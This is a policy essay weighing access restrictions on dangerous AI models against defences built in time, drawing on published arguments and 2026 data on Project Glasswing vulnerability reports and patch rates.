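Nobody can watch every careful attacker, so some protection has to come from defences that are ready before an attack. Restricting access to dangerous AI could give people more time to build those defences, and sharing safety research could help them finish sooner, so the two policies may complement each other.

### Months of exposure

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a restricted model, which only its developer and a few chosen partners can use. Let *L* be the number of months until individuals can run a model with the same capability, and *D* the number of months until defences against it are in place. Individuals then have the capability, while everyone else lacks a defence, for

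exposure = max(0, D − L)

months. If the defences are ready first, exposure is zero.

| Policy | L | D | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction, no sharing | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Shared research speeds up defence | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Restrictions delay access | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Both | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Shared research also helps attackers, no restrictions | 2 | 6 | 4 |

These numbers are invented, though an L of 4 is within recent estimates of the open-weight lag. Either policy alone cuts exposure from eight months to two, and together they eliminate it.

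Publication reduces exposure if it shortens D by more than it shortens L. In the last row, it takes six months off D and two off L, so exposure falls from eight months to four. Restrictions make the loss of time in L easier to tolerate. If restrictions raised L to 10 and publication cut it to 8, defences would still be ready in time.

The formula gives the number of months of exposure, not the number of victims. If each month of exposure carried a 2% chance of a catastrophic attack, the total chance would be about 15% over eight months, 8% over four months and 4% over two.

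L depends on the attacker's quickest route, which is usually to download a finished model rather than train one. Restricting training compute therefore raises L only if it delays the companies that release open-weight models. Keeping weights private and guarding them against theft affect L more directly. D depends on the slowest defenders, because an attacker can choose to target a hospital that hasn't updated its software.

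If no defence will ever exist, D is infinite and restriction only postpones the harm. The delay still has some value, because people are safe in the meantime and somebody may find a defence after all.

### Denying access to dangerous people

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to treat advanced AI chips much like enriched uranium and keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. They would let a technology spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it helps attackers more and could cause a catastrophe. If it helps attackers more but the harm would stay local, they consider it debatable whether to restrict it.

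Hendrycks and colleagues think AI that can engineer pathogens or attack critical infrastructure belongs in the restricted group. A virus can spread faster than anyone can develop a cure. Power grids and water systems suffer from "patch lag", where operators leave flaws unrepaired for years or decades because they can't interrupt the service or because the software's maker has gone out of business. In both fields D is very long, so Hendrycks and colleagues concentrate on L.

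Governments would license sales of advanced chips and track where they go. AI companies would guard their model weights well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, though not a superpower's spies. They would also screen requests and give fuller access only to customers they had checked, such as virologists. An international agreement could ban the release of weights for any model as capable as an expert virologist.

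The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, objects that this plan would have to cover more and more computers over time. A government can follow the most advanced models by watching the largest computing clusters. But preventing terrorism means controlling a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox, and the cost of reaching any fixed level keeps falling, as Pilz, Heim and Brown also argued. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

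Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that guarding weights and checking customers don't depend on the price of chips, and that even a temporary delay could prevent an attack. Barnett also considers releasing a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government can later lift restrictions on one. These are good reasons to delay a release, but the delay can't last forever if training keeps getting cheaper.

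### Using the delay

Toner calls the time before a capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", which is L in the formula. She wants governments to use this time to expand disease monitoring, stockpile protective equipment, get the newest models' abilities into widely used security software and help infrastructure operators improve their security. She says she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

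To lengthen the buffer, she suggests that developers could keep their newest models private for a while and researchers could get better at forecasting dangerous capabilities. A forecast lets defenders start before the capability arrives, though it doesn't delay the attacker. If defenders need 12 months and start 5 months early, D falls from 12 months to 7.

Forecasts can be wrong. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were close to doing so. But the 2025 laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from the models then available. A false alarm does little harm when the preparation is useful anyway, as disease monitoring is.

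A more serious problem, which Toner accepts, is that the buffer may be too short. She notes that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would cut L to zero. Several threats could also arrive at once. She argues that using whatever time is available is still a better aim than trying to deny access indefinitely.

That seems like the right priority, but it doesn't show that the time will be enough. With an open-weight lag of four to seven months, a water company would struggle to replace its old software before the buffer ran out. Toner writes that delaying open releases by a year or two isn't far from her view, and her plan may well need a delay that long.

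### Resilience and adaptation

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect less from delay. They argue that restrictions can gain only a few months, because open-weight models and paid online access give the public capabilities close to the frontier. To gain more time, governments would have to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps control what researchers publish. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

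Their main evidence comes from software security. For years, programs called fuzzers, which feed unusual input to software until something breaks, have found flaws at a scale people can't match. Anyone can download them, and defenders made them a standard tool. But for a time during the transition to the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. François and colleagues cite a similar judgement from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that most security experts think openly available security tools help defenders more than they help attackers.

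This precedent may not apply to biology, because no software update can stop a virus that is already spreading. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can make the materials and equipment harder to get. The laboratory trial supports this reply, since novices had difficulty, but it is less reassuring about trained biologists.

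Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that governments are bad at building resilience. It takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the US federal government has so far done little. They answer that relying on restriction alone would be worse, because a single breakthrough that made training cheap could defeat it with no other defense ready. But if governments are bad at building resilience, D will be long, which makes any delay more valuable. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, so they are closer to Toner than their emphasis suggests.

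In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) treat restriction and adaptation as complements. They compare the combination to climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and prepare for the warming that happens anyway. Adaptation can make misuse harder to attempt, stop an attempt from succeeding or limit the damage afterwards. Against a terrorist attack on a power grid, for example, governments could cooperate to track down the attackers, operators could patch their systems, and hospitals could install backup power. The exposure formula leaves out measures like backup power, which reduce damage even while other defences are unfinished.

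Adaptation can be very slow. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking, and accept that AI may move faster than institutions can respond. They suggest releasing models in stages to gain time, and using the most capable ones for defence before attackers have anything similar. They don't claim that the measures in their examples would work, so the paper is more useful for finding options than for judging whether adaptation can keep up.

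### Defences outside the AI system

A software patch protects people only once they install it. Before that, somebody has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real and tell the program's maintainers, who then have to write the patch and release it. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but D will hardly fall unless the later steps speed up too.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one of the most promising defences against biological weapons. Laboratories usually buy DNA from specialised companies, which can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms, check the customer and refuse anything suspicious. The companies need to know which sequences are dangerous, including any that an AI system has designed to look unlike known pathogens. Publishing all of this information would show attackers what the screening misses, so researchers would do better to share the most sensitive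 parts only with the screening companies. An attacker could still look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so Toner favours screening rules like those in President Biden's revoked executive order.

Fraud detection systems learn what normal activity looks like, so a bank can hold a payment that doesn't fit a customer's habits without knowing whether a person or an AI system wrote the email that prompted it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes training AI systems on both normal activity and known attacks to detect phishing emails, card fraud and malicious DNA designs. These systems need examples of recent attacks, which banks and AI companies could share with each other.

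Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos Preview model helped a bank detect and stop a $1.5 million transfer, which an attacker had tried to arrange by taking over a customer's email account and making fake phone calls. This is a single success reported by the model's developer, so it is weak evidence of how often such systems work.

### Early access for defenders

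The bank was a partner in Project Glasswing, which gives defenders early access to Mythos Preview, a powerful AI model. Anthropic started the project in April 2026, when it judged the model too dangerous to release to the public. It let about 50 partners use the model to find flaws in their own software, and searched open-source programs itself. Anthropic committed $100 million in credits for using the model.

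Partners found flaws quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in version 148. By October, partners had reported finding at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That figure comes from a survey of some partners and counts all the flaws they found, whether or not they were repaired.

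Repairs to open-source software have been much slower. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives the totals for May, and Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) gives those for November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

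The share of flaws patched has doubled, but the number still unpatched has tripled. At the average pace since May, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the rest, even if nobody reported new ones. The real pace is probably somewhat faster, because Anthropic says it misses some unannounced patches.

The security company VulnCheck counted fewer fixes than the dashboard shows, using Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes in September, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 in November, out of 37,966 findings. The resulting rate of 0.6% is too harsh a measure because most of those findings had not yet reached a maintainer. The ledger may also show fewer fixes because it gives details only after a disclosure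 period ends.

Poor reports waste maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Help Net Security reports figures from Echo, a software supply chain company, on 27 flaws with public identification numbers. Mythos had rated eight of them critical, but only one kept that rating after independent scoring and the maintainers' review. A flaw can look critical in the code but matter little in practice if, for example, an attacker would need a privileged password to exploit it.

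Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that outsiders couldn't check the data. Anthropic has since added more details to its ledger. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, although AISI had independently measured a large jump in Mythos's cyber capability.

The project seems to have shortened D most for organisations that employ people to repair their own code. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already publicly available. Many open-source programs depend on volunteers, and the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes them as under more stress than ever, partly because of AI-generated bug reports. Some volunteers asked Anthropic to slow down. Paying people to check reports and write patches would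 probably help these programs more than finding additional flaws.

By October, no open-weight model seemed to have matched Mythos Preview's jump in cyber capability, so defenders had gained at least six months. But most of the open-source flaws reported to maintainers during that time still had no known patch in early November, and an attacker with a comparable model could find many of them too.

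### Who restrictions shut out

When a company releases an open-weight model, attackers anywhere can download it that day. Early access to restricted models goes only to selected defenders, so D may fall for Mozilla but stay the same for a small software firm in Brazil.

Gomes argues that restrictions could deepen this inequality. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China about 15%. Most other countries can't train a leading model, and without open weights they would have to send their data to foreign providers. Those countries would also have less influence over the rules for using AI.

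Independent safety researchers face a similar problem. In October 2026, Anthropic reorganised its programme for vetted security users into three tiers. According to CNA, researchers can apply for the basic tier if they have a record of reporting vulnerabilities, but only organisations can apply for the tier that allows simulated attacks. Talented newcomers with no record or organisation therefore qualify for neither tier. Researchers who want to test Anthropic's own safeguards may also need Anthropic's permission, even though they are trying to hold the company to account.

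Lawfare warns that a government licensing process with unclear standards might reward companies for getting on well with the government instead of for making safe models. It would also miss dangers from models that companies use internally without releasing them. Hendrycks and colleagues have doubts about licensing too, because few agencies have the expertise to keep up with AI safeguards. They suggest making developers partly liable by default when someone uses their models to cause great harm. That would avoid the need for government approval, but a company worried about lawsuits might give even fewer outsiders access.

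### Reserved compute and vetted access

Governments or companies could set aside computing power for independent safety research. The experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, which tested whether filtering training data makes a model safer, gives a rough idea of the cost. Comparing two models the size of theirs, each trained on a trillion tokens, takes about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, or $130,000 at the reference budget's prices. A hundred such comparisons would cost $13 million, about an eighth of the credits Anthropic committed to Glasswing.

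Researchers could use reserved compute to train new models, but it wouldn't let them study the most capable existing ones. Gomes describes an arrangement that could help, in which users get subsidised access to a monitored cloud service. If the service allowed it, researchers could examine and fine-tune a restricted model there without downloading the weights. Gomes expects the arrangement to keep more users where auditors can see them, although people determined to avoid oversight would still go elsewhere. Researchers would also have to trust the operator with their unpublished work.

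Vetting suits people who need dangerous capabilities for legitimate work, such as virologists and security testers. A company can withdraw access from anyone who abuses it, but the hacktivist who used stolen API keys shows that checking the customer doesn't always identify the user. Universities could vouch for newcomers who have no record. An independent body could hear appeals, so that a company couldn't exclude its critics without giving a reason. Each additional user might leak something, so access to the most dangerous capabilities would still have to be limited to a few people.

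There is also a case for ending restrictions once the defences are ready. In the example where both policies remove exposure, defences are in place after six months but the restrictions last for ten. The last four months guard against delays, but they also keep legitimate users out. A government could link the end date to progress on defence, such as the share of serious flaws that infrastructure operators have patched. For a threat with no defence in sight, restrictions would never end under that rule, and the government would have to maintain them for as long as it could enforce them.
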